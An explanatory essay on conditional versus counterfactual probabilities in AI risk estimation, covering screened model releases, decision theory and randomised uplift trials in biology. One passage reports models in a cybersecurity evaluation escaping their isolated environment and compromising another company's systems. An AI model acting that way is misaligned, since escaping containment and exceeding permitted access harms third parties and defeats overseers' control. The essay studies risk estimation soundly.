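# Conditional and counterfactual probabilities in estimating harms that need a rare trigger

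## What a rare trigger does to a risk estimate

Estimates of risk usually take the form of a probability that some harm follows from some action. For one action and one harm there are two such probabilities, and they can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. The *conditional probability* is the probability of the harm among the cases in which people took the action. The *counterfactual probability* is the probability that the harm would follow if someone took the action, whether or not anyone in fact does. The two agree when the choice of action has nothing to do with how dangerous the case is. They separate when people look at the danger first and act accordingly, as an AI developer does who releases only the models that look safe. (Philosophers disagree about which of the two ought to guide a decision.)

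The gap is easy to miss when the harm can occur only if a rare precondition, or *trigger*, is met. For an AI model, the trigger might be a capable attacker's attempt to misuse it, or an unusual input that sets off behaviour nobody saw in testing. For most models, the trigger doesn't occur in most years, so a year without harm is normal for both safe and dangerous models.

### Trigger and response

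Call the action A, the trigger T and the harm H. Because H never occurs without T, the probability of harm given the action splits into two factors:

P(H | A) = P(T | A) × P(H | T, A)

The risk estimate multiplies the chance that the trigger occurs once someone has taken the action by the chance that harm follows if it does. Suppose a released model has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting its trigger in a year, and a 95% chance of causing harm if it does. The product is 0.000095, which looks reassuring. A second model that is 100 times as likely to meet its trigger, but has only a 0.95% chance of then causing harm, has the same product. If the trigger were certain, the first model would have a 95% chance of causing harm, while the second would have a chance of less than 1%. The first model seems safe only because its trigger is rare. The developer does not control that rarity, and an attacker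 could end it in a day by publishing a method that works.

An estimate also has to state whose attempt counts as the trigger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, makes this point. It classes a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and how much a constraint matters depends on what the actor already has. A novice lacks materials, equipment and skill that a state laboratory has, so the same model may bring the laboratory within reach of a weapon and leave the novice far from one. The first factor is large and the second small if T means "anyone tries", and the reverse is true if T means "a well-equipped group tries". Either definition can give a correct product, but an analyst who takes the first factor from one and the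 second from the other gets a meaningless number.

### Finding that an action was taken, and taking it

Statisticians distinguish the two probabilities with the *do-operator*, a notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(H | A) is the probability of harm when one *finds* that A is true, while P(H | do(A)) is the probability of harm when someone *makes* A true. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) explains the second as the frequency of an outcome if a treatment were enforced across the whole population.

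*Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers and lung cancer. People with stained fingers get lung cancer more often because smoking causes both. Scrubbing off the stains would not change their cancer risk. When a common cause makes P(H | A) differ from P(H | do(A)) in this way, it is called *confounding*.

The arithmetic of the difference is simple. Let Z be the common cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive what they call the adjustment formula:

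P(H | do(A)) = Σ P(H | A, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z

The ordinary conditional probability has the same form with different weights:

P(H | A) = Σ P(H | A, Z = z) × P(Z = z | A)

Both expressions average the same risks. The first weights each kind of case by its share of the whole population, and the second by its share of the cases in which people took the action. If Z has no influence on the action, the two sets of weights are equal and so are the two probabilities. A randomised experiment achieves this by using a coin toss, which Z does not affect, to decide who gets the treatment.

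Confounding makes stained fingers look dangerous, although they are harmless. When release decisions are careful, confounding instead makes releasing a model look less dangerous than it is, because the release is a sign that the model is safe.

### A screened release, worked through

In a hypothetical example, a developer screens 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The screen stops 90 of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones, and the developer releases the remaining 10 dangerous models and 900 safe ones. A released dangerous model meets its trigger with probability 0.02 a year and then causes harm with probability 0.5, so its yearly risk of causing harm is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Safe models cause no harm even if they meet a trigger, and unreleased models cause no harm either.

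| Which model | Share dangerous | Probability of harm in a year, if released |
|---|---|---|
| One that passed the screen | 10 in 910, about 1.1% | 0.00011 |
| A candidate picked at random | 100 in 1,000, or 10% | 0.001 |
| One that the screen stopped | 90 in 90, or 100% | 0.01 |

The first row is P(H | A), the figure an incident register would approach if it ran long enough. The second row, P(H | do(A)), is nine times as large. The third is about 91 times as large as the first, and is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to overrule the screen and release a particular model.

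That third figure is also a counterfactual probability, but the do-operator alone cannot express it. Pearl points out that questions about how the unexposed would have fared under exposure need a richer notation, because they combine what happened to a case with what would have happened to it. In this example, we can still calculate the figure, x, from the risk of a random candidate, which is a weighted average over released and withheld models. Solving 0.001 = 0.91 × 0.00011 + 0.09 × x gives x = 0.01.

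Over a year, the ten dangerous models in circulation have a 90% chance of causing no harm (0.99 to the tenth power). Suppose they cause none. The developer sees 910 models and no harms, and someone proposes dropping the screen because it costs money and has held back 90 products. Dropping it would raise the expected number of harms from 0.1 to 1 a year. Even so, the first year without screening would have a 37% chance of passing without harm, which would seem to the proposer to confirm the decision.

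More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Suppose another developer has only 11 dangerous models among 1,000 candidates, and its screen withholds 90 models at random. It also releases 910 models, about ten of them dangerous, and they do harm at the same rate of 0.00011. This developer could drop its screen without raising the risk per model. An outsider who saw only the number of models withheld and the harms from those released could never tell the two developers apart. Pearl makes the general point that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, so someone has to assume what causes what. He adds that the error from a wrong guess about an ordinary statistical quantity tends to shrink as the sample grows, whereas a wrong causal assumption distorts the answer at any sample size.

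A good record among released models is evidence about those models, but judging how useful the screen is requires finding out about the models it stopped.

### The same problem in courts and banks

Criminologists and economists encountered this problem well before AI developers did, and they call it *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes it for bail. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others. A detained defendant cannot fail to appear in court and has little opportunity to commit a new crime, so nobody observes what that person would have done if released. Banks likewise never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers who tested credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants systematically misjudged the algorithms'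 accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Under some conditions, one can infer results for the whole pool from the selected cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers when two conditions hold. First, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to let a case through must be unrelated to how it would turn out. Second, every kind of case must have some real chance of getting through, a condition called strict overlap. If the decision-maker used unrecorded information, the paper offers only ranges, and only for certain measures of error.

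Both conditions can fail in model release. The first fails whenever a developer withholds a model partly on a hunch that no one wrote down. The second, overlap, holds in the worked example because the screen misses one dangerous model in ten. Each dangerous model released can therefore represent ten dangerous candidates, and reweighting by ten recovers the 0.001. This requires knowing which released models are dangerous and how often the screen misses, and the incident register records neither. If the screen were perfect, overlap would fail. P(H | A) would be zero, P(H | do(A)) would still be 0.001, and no record of released models, however long, would contain a case that could help estimate the difference.

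Real screens also miss some dangerous models more often than others. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which dangers lie on a single scale and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true level. The chance that a model with true danger level d scores below a threshold t is exp(−S), where S is the sensitivity of the tests added up from t to d. A miss rate of 10% corresponds to S of about 2.3. S is smaller for a model just over the threshold than for one far beyond it, so the tests are more likely to miss the first. If real screens behave this way, the dangerous models that are released are on the whole less dangerous than those withheld, and the record of released models understates the risk of a withheld model by even more than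 the factor of 91.

The figure of 0.001 depends on several assumptions. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the adjustment formula by assuming that the intervention changes neither the mix of cases in the population nor the way each kind of case responds. They also ignore side effects of the intervention. A developer that dropped its screen might violate all of these assumptions. Its engineers would no longer be building models to pass the screen, so the share of dangerous candidates could rise above 10%, and attackers who heard about the change might try more often than before.

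### Who supplies the trigger

Whether someone observes the action or sets it is a separate question from whether the trigger arises by itself or a tester creates it. People often confuse the two, as if a hard enough test of any model must reveal what would happen if developers released every model. Continuing the example gives four different numbers.

| | Trigger arises by itself | Tester creates the trigger |
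|---|---|---|
| Models that passed the screen | 0.00011 a year | 0.0055 per trigger |
| Any candidate, released or not | 0.001 a year | 0.05 per trigger |

A team that attacks models already on the market is in the top right cell. It no longer has to wait for a rare event, which is a large gain, but it is still testing a selected group, so its result is one-ninth of what the same attack would give on all candidates. To move down a row, the team would need access to the models that were never released.

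Moving from the right column to the left requires the trigger rate. Multiplying by 0.02 works in the example because the tester's trigger is assumed to be just like the natural one. In practice, that assumption is doubtful. Attackers choose their targets and persist with whatever seems to be working, so a natural trigger tends to occur where a harmful response is more likely. This is another case of confounding, here between T and H. A tester may also be less skilled than the worst attacker, or better informed. CSIS notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to.

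Creating the trigger can also cause the harm. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. That damage happened before any release decision. The worked example sets the risk of an unreleased model at zero, but the true figure is higher, so estimating the risk that release *adds* requires subtracting the risk the model poses unreleased.

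### Per interaction, per model, per year

The screening example's three main figures, 0.00011, 0.001 and 0.01, are each for one model over one year. The unit matters because a released model followed for ten years has a probability of harm of about 0.001, about the same as a random candidate in a single year.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not specify which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this ambiguity with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast may mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days, or that the chance of rain at any given minute is 40%, in which case a day without rain is very unlikely. For an AI system, the probability could similarly be that a particular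 interaction causes harm, or that at least one interaction causes harm during the year.

If each interaction causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harm in n interactions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, the probability of at least one harm is about 0.001 over a thousand interactions, 0.63 over a million, and 0.99995 over ten million. A provider whose system handles ten million interactions a year could truthfully report a risk of one in a million per interaction, even though the system is practically certain to do harm within the year.

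The formula assumes that interactions are independent, and uncertainty about the model itself violates that assumption. Suppose one candidate in ten causes harm once in 100,000 interactions and the other nine never do. The average over candidates is again one in a million. But ten million interactions with one randomly chosen candidate have only a 0.1 probability of leading to harm, because they all involve the same model, which has a 0.9 probability of being harmless. The correct estimate comes from applying the formula to each kind of model separately and then averaging the results.

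Gasiola and colleagues also point out that the risk estimate for an event nobody has yet observed depends on how the analyst interprets probability. An analyst who equates probability with observed frequency will put the risk at zero, while one who starts from a prior, a probability assigned before the data come in, will put it above zero. Under the frequency interpretation, providers benefit from collecting little data, since a harm that no one has looked for has an observed frequency of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers and deployers, to whom the Act leaves much of the assessment, may pick whichever interpretation puts their system in a lower risk class. They recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations at once.

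## Theory: which probability should guide a decision

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which of the two probabilities should guide a decision. *Evidential decision theory* uses the conditional probability, which is how likely each outcome is given that a person performs the act. *Causal decision theory* uses the counterfactual probability, which depends on what the act would bring about.

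### Two kinds of expected utility

Both schools multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the products. They disagree only about the probability. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out both formulas. The evidential one, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O), summed over the outcomes O

where D(O) is the desirability of outcome O. The causal one, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, is

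U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

A □→ O means "if I did A, O would happen", and P(A □→ O) is the probability that this counterfactual is true.

The two formulas disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected them to take both. With dollars as the measure of desirability, the evidential formula gives

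V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The predictor need not be anywhere near this good. One box has the higher V whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

In Gibbard and Harper's formula, let m be the probability that the million is in the closed box. The predictor has already acted, so m is the same whichever choice the person makes. The expected payoff is $1,000,000m for taking only the closed box and $1,000,000m + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the value of m.

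This is a case of confounding, because something about the person, which the predictor detected, influences both the contents of the box and the choice. Causal theorists compare one-boxing to scrubbing stained fingers in the hope of avoiding lung cancer, since the act is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't help cause it.

### The case for one box

Evidentialists can answer the comparison with stained fingers. Smokers know that they smoke, and if smoking alone explains the link between stains and cancer, smokers with clean fingers get cancer as often as other smokers. Given what a smoker knows, scrubbing is not evidence of a lower cancer risk, so it doesn't raise V. More generally, the conditional and counterfactual probabilities are equal once the decision-maker knows the value of the common cause, because neither then averages over its possible values.

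The same answer applies to the screening example, in which 10% of candidate models are dangerous but only 1.1% of those that pass the screen and reach the market are. The 1.1% is the right figure for an outsider who learns that a model is on the market and wants to bet on its safety. An evidentialist developer would not use it to judge a model that the screen had stopped, because the developer has to take the screen's verdict into account and every model that the screen stops is dangerous. The 1.1% would also be wrong for a developer thinking of dropping the screen, since 10% of models are dangerous given a policy of releasing everything. The two schools therefore disagree much less than the gap between 1.1% and 10% might suggest.

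This answer doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem, because the person choosing doesn't know what the predictor detected. Evidentialists therefore have to defend taking one box, and their simplest defence is the results. About 99% of people who take one box leave with $1 million, while about 99% of those who take both leave with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that everyone who won the million with one box could have had another $1,000 by taking both.

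*Two-boxing is irrational* offers a more careful defence, based on the aims a person can give for an act. A one-boxer's aim is to get a million dollars. Because the predictor is good, a person who has decided to take both boxes believes that the closed box is empty and expects to get $1,000. Aiming to get at least $1,000 doesn't justify their choice, since they would also expect to get that much by taking one box. The only aim that favours taking both is "to get more than I would if I took one", which can't be stated without a counterfactual.

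The argument's main premise is that a counterfactual aim can justify an act only if, together with the person's beliefs, it produces an ordinary aim that the act achieves. The paper's example is a trader who cares only about doing better than a rival would have done in the same negotiation. The trader can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and believes that the rival would have made $1 million. This produces the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million. Two-boxers believe that the closed box is empty and that taking it alone would therefore yield nothing, so their ordinary aim is to get more than nothing. But the evidence still indicates that people who take only the closed box get more than nothing, so this aim doesn't favour taking both.

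Two-boxers can reject the premise, and the paper acknowledges that they must. They can say that doing better than the alternative would have done is a good reason to act, whether or not anyone can restate it without a counterfactual. Causal decision theory consists of such comparisons, so its supporters have little reason to accept a premise that rules out those comparisons. There is also a problem with what two-boxers are supposed to believe after deciding. Once they are certain of taking both boxes, the probability that they take one is zero, so the probability of a million given one box is undefined, as the paper notes. It is then hard to see why they should still be bound by that conditional probability.

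Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula favours taking one box. Suppose the predictor is right in the actual situation and in every situation much like it. Then "if I took one box, the predictor would have expected it" and "if I took one box, the million would be there" are both true. With desirabilities of 100 for $1,000,000 and 10 for $1,000, the formula gives a U of 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both.

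Gibbard and Harper avoid this result by reading the counterfactual in a *non-backtracking* way, holding the past fixed while varying the act. Dorst objects that varying the act often changes what would have been true in the past, even without backward causation. Suppose someone's only chance in life to visit the zoo is today. If they went, it would have been true a year ago that they were a year away from visiting the zoo, but today's decision doesn't cause anything last year. Dorst concludes that we can't work out what an act causes from counterfactuals alone.

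*Two-boxing is irrational* also doubts that ordinary English works as Gibbard and Harper need, but allows them to stipulate the reading they want. That seems right, although the theory then depends on a prior judgement about what an act can influence. Pearl's do-operator involves the same stipulation, since setting A by intervention leaves the normal causes of A unchanged.

### Why "if" does not carry the conditional probability

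The probability of "if A, then C" seems to equal P(C | A) for some sentences, but it does not for all. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, compares "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" with "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have". The first is an *indicative* conditional, and almost everyone accepts it, because someone certainly shot Kennedy. The second is a counterfactual, and few people would accept it without evidence of a second gunman.

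Ernest Adams proposed that P(C | A) determines how assertable the indicative conditional "if A, then C" is. The simplest explanation would be that the conditional has a meaning that makes its probability of truth equal to P(C | A). In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, Lewis (1976) argued that no such meaning exists, except in trivial cases. Let A → C stand for the conditional, whatever it means, and suppose that P(A → C) = P(C | A) for every set of probabilities that could represent someone's beliefs. Take a person who thinks that A might be true with C and might be true without it.

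1. The person's probability for the conditional is an average over the cases where C is true and where it is false: P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) × P(not-C).
2. If the person learned C, their new probabilities would be their old ones conditional on C. The supposed equation applies to these as well, so P(A → C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1.
3. If they learned not-C instead, the same reasoning gives P(A → C | not-C) = P(C | A and not-C) = 0.
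4. Substituting these values into the first step gives P(A → C) = P(C).
5. By the supposition, P(A → C) is also equal to P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C), which means that A is no evidence either way about C.

The equation could hold in general only if nothing were ever evidence for anything else. In the screening example, let A be "the developer releases this model" and C be "this model is dangerous". Then P(C | A) is 1.1% and P(C) is 10%, but by the proof, they would be equal if the equation held in general.

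The first four steps give 10% here, the correct probability for the counterfactual. Steps 2 and 3 hold for the counterfactual even without the supposed equation, because releasing the model would not change whether it is dangerous. The error is the assumption in step 5 that the result must also equal P(C | A).

Lewis was arguing against an account of indicative conditionals. But his proof's only assumption about the meaning of the arrow is that it stays the same across people and states of belief, so the proof applies to conditionals in general, including counterfactuals.

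Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answers two objections. The first is that nobody's total evidence could be as unspecific as not-C, so the third step describes something that never happens. Lewis replaces C and not-C with a finite list of specific, mutually exclusive things a person might learn, one of which is C. The terms for all the others are zero, so again P(C | A) = P(C). The second objection is that a reasonable person never becomes certain of any evidence. Lewis then lets the evidence raise the probability of C by an amount x without making C certain, and shows that the equation can't hold across a range of values of x.

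Some philosophers still defend the equation. Lewis notes that his proofs don't apply if the meaning of the conditional varies with the beliefs of the person using it. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the triviality proofs don't justify rejecting Adams's thesis, because they rely on too strong a notion of what makes a constraint on belief a rational requirement. Wolfgang Schwarz defends a proposal by Lewis that obtains the conditional probability in a different way, and considers it incomplete but safe from the triviality results. Even if these defenses succeed, the answer to the counterfactual question about the screened model is 10%, not 1.1%, because releasing a model doesn't change whether it is dangerous.

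### Conditioning and imaging

Lewis also described an operation, which he named *imaging*, that does give counterfactuals their probability. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Conditioning on A removes the worlds in which A is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their proportions. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world in which A is false to the nearest (most similar) world in which A is true.

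If each world has exactly one nearest A-world, the probability of the counterfactual A □→ C equals the probability of C after imaging on A. The counterfactual is true in exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is a C-world. Imaging moves each world's probability to its nearest A-world, so the probability of C after imaging is the total original probability of those worlds.

Applied to a randomly chosen candidate in the screening example, the two operations give different results.

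| Candidate | Initial probability | Conditioned on release | Imaged on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and released | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Dangerous and withheld | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe and released | 0.90 | 0.989 | 0.90 |
| Safe and withheld | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning redistributes the 0.09 probability of dangerous, withheld models among released models in proportion to their existing probabilities, so nearly all of it goes to safe ones. Imaging moves the whole 0.09 to worlds in which the same dangerous models are released. Since a released dangerous model has a 0.01 probability of causing harm in a year, the probability of harm is 0.00011 after conditioning and 0.001 after imaging. These are the values of P(H | A) and P(H | do(A)) in the worked example.

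The imaged figure depends on which worlds count as nearest. The table assumes that in the nearest world where a stopped model reaches the market, the model is unchanged and the developer has overruled the screen. Someone might object that this developer would never overrule its screen, and that the nearest world is one where its engineers built a safe model in the first place. On this backtracking reading, like the one Dorst uses to defend taking one box, the 0.09 moves to the "safe and released" row, and the probability of danger after imaging is only 1%. The English sentence allows this reading, but it isn't useful to a developer considering whether to release the model it has.

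Hájek notes that a change in which worlds count as similar can change the probability of the counterfactual but not P(C | A). He rejects similarity altogether as a basis for counterfactuals. Physics leaves a tiny chance that a dropped plate would do something other than hit the floor. This chance has nothing to do with similarity, even if a world where the plate hits the floor is more like ours than one where it doesn't.

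### When no single outcome would follow

Gibbard and Harper's formula has trouble with chance because it requires that for each act some particular outcome would definitely follow. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose either $99 or $100, but suppose that there is no fact about which. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false. Both have probability zero, so U is zero for taking the bet, the same as for refusing it, and the formula permits you to accept a sure loss.

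The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a possible repair, which is to count a counterfactual as true whenever its consequent would be very likely. Hájek objects with a lottery. Suppose "very likely" means a chance above 0.999999, and a lottery with 1,000,001 tickets is never drawn. For each ticket, "if the draw took place, this ticket would lose" passes the threshold. Together these sentences imply that every ticket would lose, yet we know that some ticket would win. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. Hájek thinks even a chance of exactly 1 isn't enough. A radium atom has zero chance of decaying at one precise instant, but it might decay at that instant, so he concludes that it is false that it would not.

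Hájek concludes that most counterfactuals people assert are false, including "if I had dropped the plate, it would have fallen to the floor". He admits that this conflicts with common sense. Similar counterfactuals that claim only a probability, such as "if I had dropped the plate, it would very probably have fallen to the floor", can still be true.

This problem arises when harm needs a rare trigger. In the screening example, a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing harm in a year after release. If Hájek is right, "this model would cause harm this year" is false for every candidate, including the dangerous ones. Gibbard and Harper's formula would then give harm a probability of zero, even though the risk is real.

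Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms both solved this problem by averaging over chances. Let K be a hypothesis that settles what the chance of each outcome would be under each act. The probability that O would follow from A is then

Σ P(K) × (the chance of O if A, according to K), summed over the hypotheses K

For the bet, the only hypothesis is that the coin is fair. Accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.50 dollars, so refusing is better. In the screening example, the model is dangerous with probability 0.1 and safe with probability 0.9. Its chance of causing harm if released is 0.01 if it is dangerous and zero if it is safe, so the average chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.001.

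This is the adjustment formula from statistics, with K in place of the common cause Z. Weighting by P(K | A) instead would give the evidentialist's 0.00011.

Lewis defines K as a set of counterfactuals about what the chances would be under each act. Skyrms thought ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous, and defined K as a complete description of the factors that affect the outcome but the decision-maker can't influence. Gallow shows that the two versions give the same results as long as K and the act together determine the chances, and K includes no advance information about how chance events turn out. Skyrms's definition is easier to apply in practice because an analyst can list and investigate the factors it covers.

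Skyrms's version also avoids a weakness in Gibbard and Harper's formula that *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes. Someone enjoys walking, but not in the rain. It is raining heavily, and they are 80% sure that they will stay in. They divide the possibilities into "rain" and "no rain", but describe the second as "either it isn't raining, or I walk if and only if I don't actually walk". The added clause changes nothing in a description of the real world, because it is a contradiction there. But it can be true inside a counterfactual, because a person who actually stays in does walk in the imagined world. The probability that this second state would hold if the person walked is therefore at least 80%. If a dry walk is worth 5 and a wet one −5, walking scores at least 3 and staying in scores at most 1, so the redundant clause leads the formula to recommend walking in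 heavy rain. Skyrms's formula uses the plain probability of each hypothesis, which is the same under any equivalent description.

Even the chances may be indeterminate. James Joyce, a philosopher who builds causal decision theory on imaging, allows for this by requiring the probability that harm would follow to be at least the expected chance of harm and at most one minus the expected chance of no harm. Suppose that 50 of the 900 safe candidates in the screening example are a new kind of model, for which no fact settles what the chance of harm would be. The lower limit remains 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The upper limit is 1 − (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.85 × 1) = 0.051. These 5% of candidates make the upper limit about fifty times the lower one, and studying the other 95% more closely would not narrow the range by much.

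An expected chance describes how likely a harm is before the event. Whether a harm that has already occurred would have happened without the action is a separate question, and answering it requires what Pearl calls the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

### Triggers that have never occurred

Developers release models all the time, but a trigger may never have occurred at all. The usual definition of the probability of harm given a trigger T is the ratio

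P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T)

which is undefined if P(T) is zero.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio definition is faulty because it gives no answer when the condition has probability zero. If a point is chosen at random on a perfect sphere, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, is surely one half. But the equator is a line with no area, so the probability of landing on it is zero and the ratio is undefined. Similarly, if a coin landed heads at noon, then a minute later the chance that it landed tails is zero. Still, given that it landed tails, the probability that it landed tails must be 1. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion and defining ordinary probability in terms of it. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, describes this as a challenge to a formula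 most people take to be a definition.

Hájek's claim is about conditional probabilities, but counterfactuals can also make sense when the condition has probability zero. In the screening example, the developer never releases a model that the screen has stopped. The probability that a model is both stopped and released is therefore zero, so the ratio defining the probability of harm given both is undefined. It still makes sense to say that if the developer released such a model, its chance of causing harm would be 0.01 a year.

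Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on events of zero probability are mostly more trouble than they are worth. The equator example shows one difficulty. A natural way to get the answer of one half is to calculate the ratio for a thin band around the equator and let the band's width shrink to zero. Hájek points out that the result depends on the band's shape. If the band is always twice as wide in the west as in the east, the ratio approaches two thirds. Estimating the response to an unseen trigger from similar triggers raises the same problem, because the answer depends on which similar triggers the analyst chooses and how they approach the unseen one.

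An analyst can avoid dividing by zero by giving every possible trigger at least a small probability. Lewis considers this reasonable for ordinary people, who may misread their evidence and should not rule anything out completely. But the resulting ratio may still have no evidence to support it. Suppose two analysts both put the probability of a trigger at one in a million. One puts the probability of trigger and harm together at 0.9 in a million, and the other at 0.01 in a million. The first estimate implies that a trigger would lead to harm 90% of the time, and the second implies 1%. Both analysts put the overall risk below one in a million, and no practical amount of observation would show which of them is right.

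A long record without triggers doesn't help to choose between the conditional and counterfactual probabilities of harm. Let t be the probability of a trigger in a year and q the probability that harm follows from one. If years are independent, the probability of n years without a trigger is (1 − t)^n, which doesn't depend on q. Such a record is a reason to lower the estimate of t, but it gives no information about q unless the analyst has a separate reason to think that t and q are related. The estimated yearly probability of harm from a trigger, t × q, may therefore become very small while q remains as uncertain as before.

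Any support for q has to come from outside the record. Hájek's 2014 paper gives an example where such support is easy to find. Nobody tossed a particular fair die at noon, but if someone had, the chance of a number greater than 1 would have been 5/6. Tosses of many similar dice support this figure, as do the symmetry of the cube and what we know about how dice tumble. In Skyrms's terms, we know the factors in K from other cases, and we know how they determine the chances.

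"If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" lacks this kind of support. Hájek points out that Oswald could have failed to kill Kennedy in many ways. He might have missed, stayed at home, joined the Secret Service or never been born. Each would have had different consequences, and there may be no chance that corresponds to the whole collection. Treating conditional probability as basic wouldn't supply one, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a conditional probability exists for every condition. A trigger defined as "someone misuses the system" is closer to the Oswald case than to the die, which is another reason to state whose attempt counts.

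Betting can't reveal the right value either. A bet on harm given a trigger is normally void if the trigger doesn't occur, so someone who knows it won't occur has no reason to care about the odds. Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. An estimate of q for an unseen trigger can rest on a theory of how the system works or on resemblance to observed cases. Otherwise, someone has to bring about the trigger, or a safe imitation of it, and watch what happens.

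## Randomised trials of AI assistance

Researchers can imitate a trigger safely by asking volunteers to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task. In a *randomised controlled trial*, a design familiar from medicine, they choose at random which volunteers may use an AI model. The difference in success rates between the two groups estimates *uplift*, which is how much access to the model increases a person's chance of completing the task.

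### Why usage data mislead

In a hypothetical example, 800 novices and 200 trained biologists attempt a difficult laboratory task. Using an AI model doubles everyone's chance of success, from 2% to 4% for novices and from 20% to 40% for biologists. Novices feel a greater need for help, so 90% of them use the model, compared with 20% of the biologists.

| Who decides who uses the model | Success with the model | Success without it |
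|---|---|---|
| Each person | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| A random draw | 11.2% | 5.6% |

A developer with perfect records of who used the model and who succeeded would see the figures in the first row. The model would appear to cut success by more than half because most of its users are novices. If skilled and determined people used the model most, the developer could just as easily make the opposite error and attribute to the model success that came from those users' ability.

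Random assignment does not depend on skill, so on average each group contains the same share of novices. The second row therefore shows P(success | do(access)) and P(success | do(no access)), and their ratio is the true factor of two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations where performance improves after staff start using AI. The staff who adopted it may already have been more motivated, or the organisation may have made other changes at the same time.

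Problems can still arise after random assignment. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway or get help from someone who has it, and a developer may update the model during the study. A trial also excludes anyone who refuses random assignment, and these may include the people who rely on AI most.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

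A random draw put 76 of them in a group that could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the draw. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

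Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Access to the model seems to have helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less trustworthy because participants decided whether to keep coming after they knew their group, so the people who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other.

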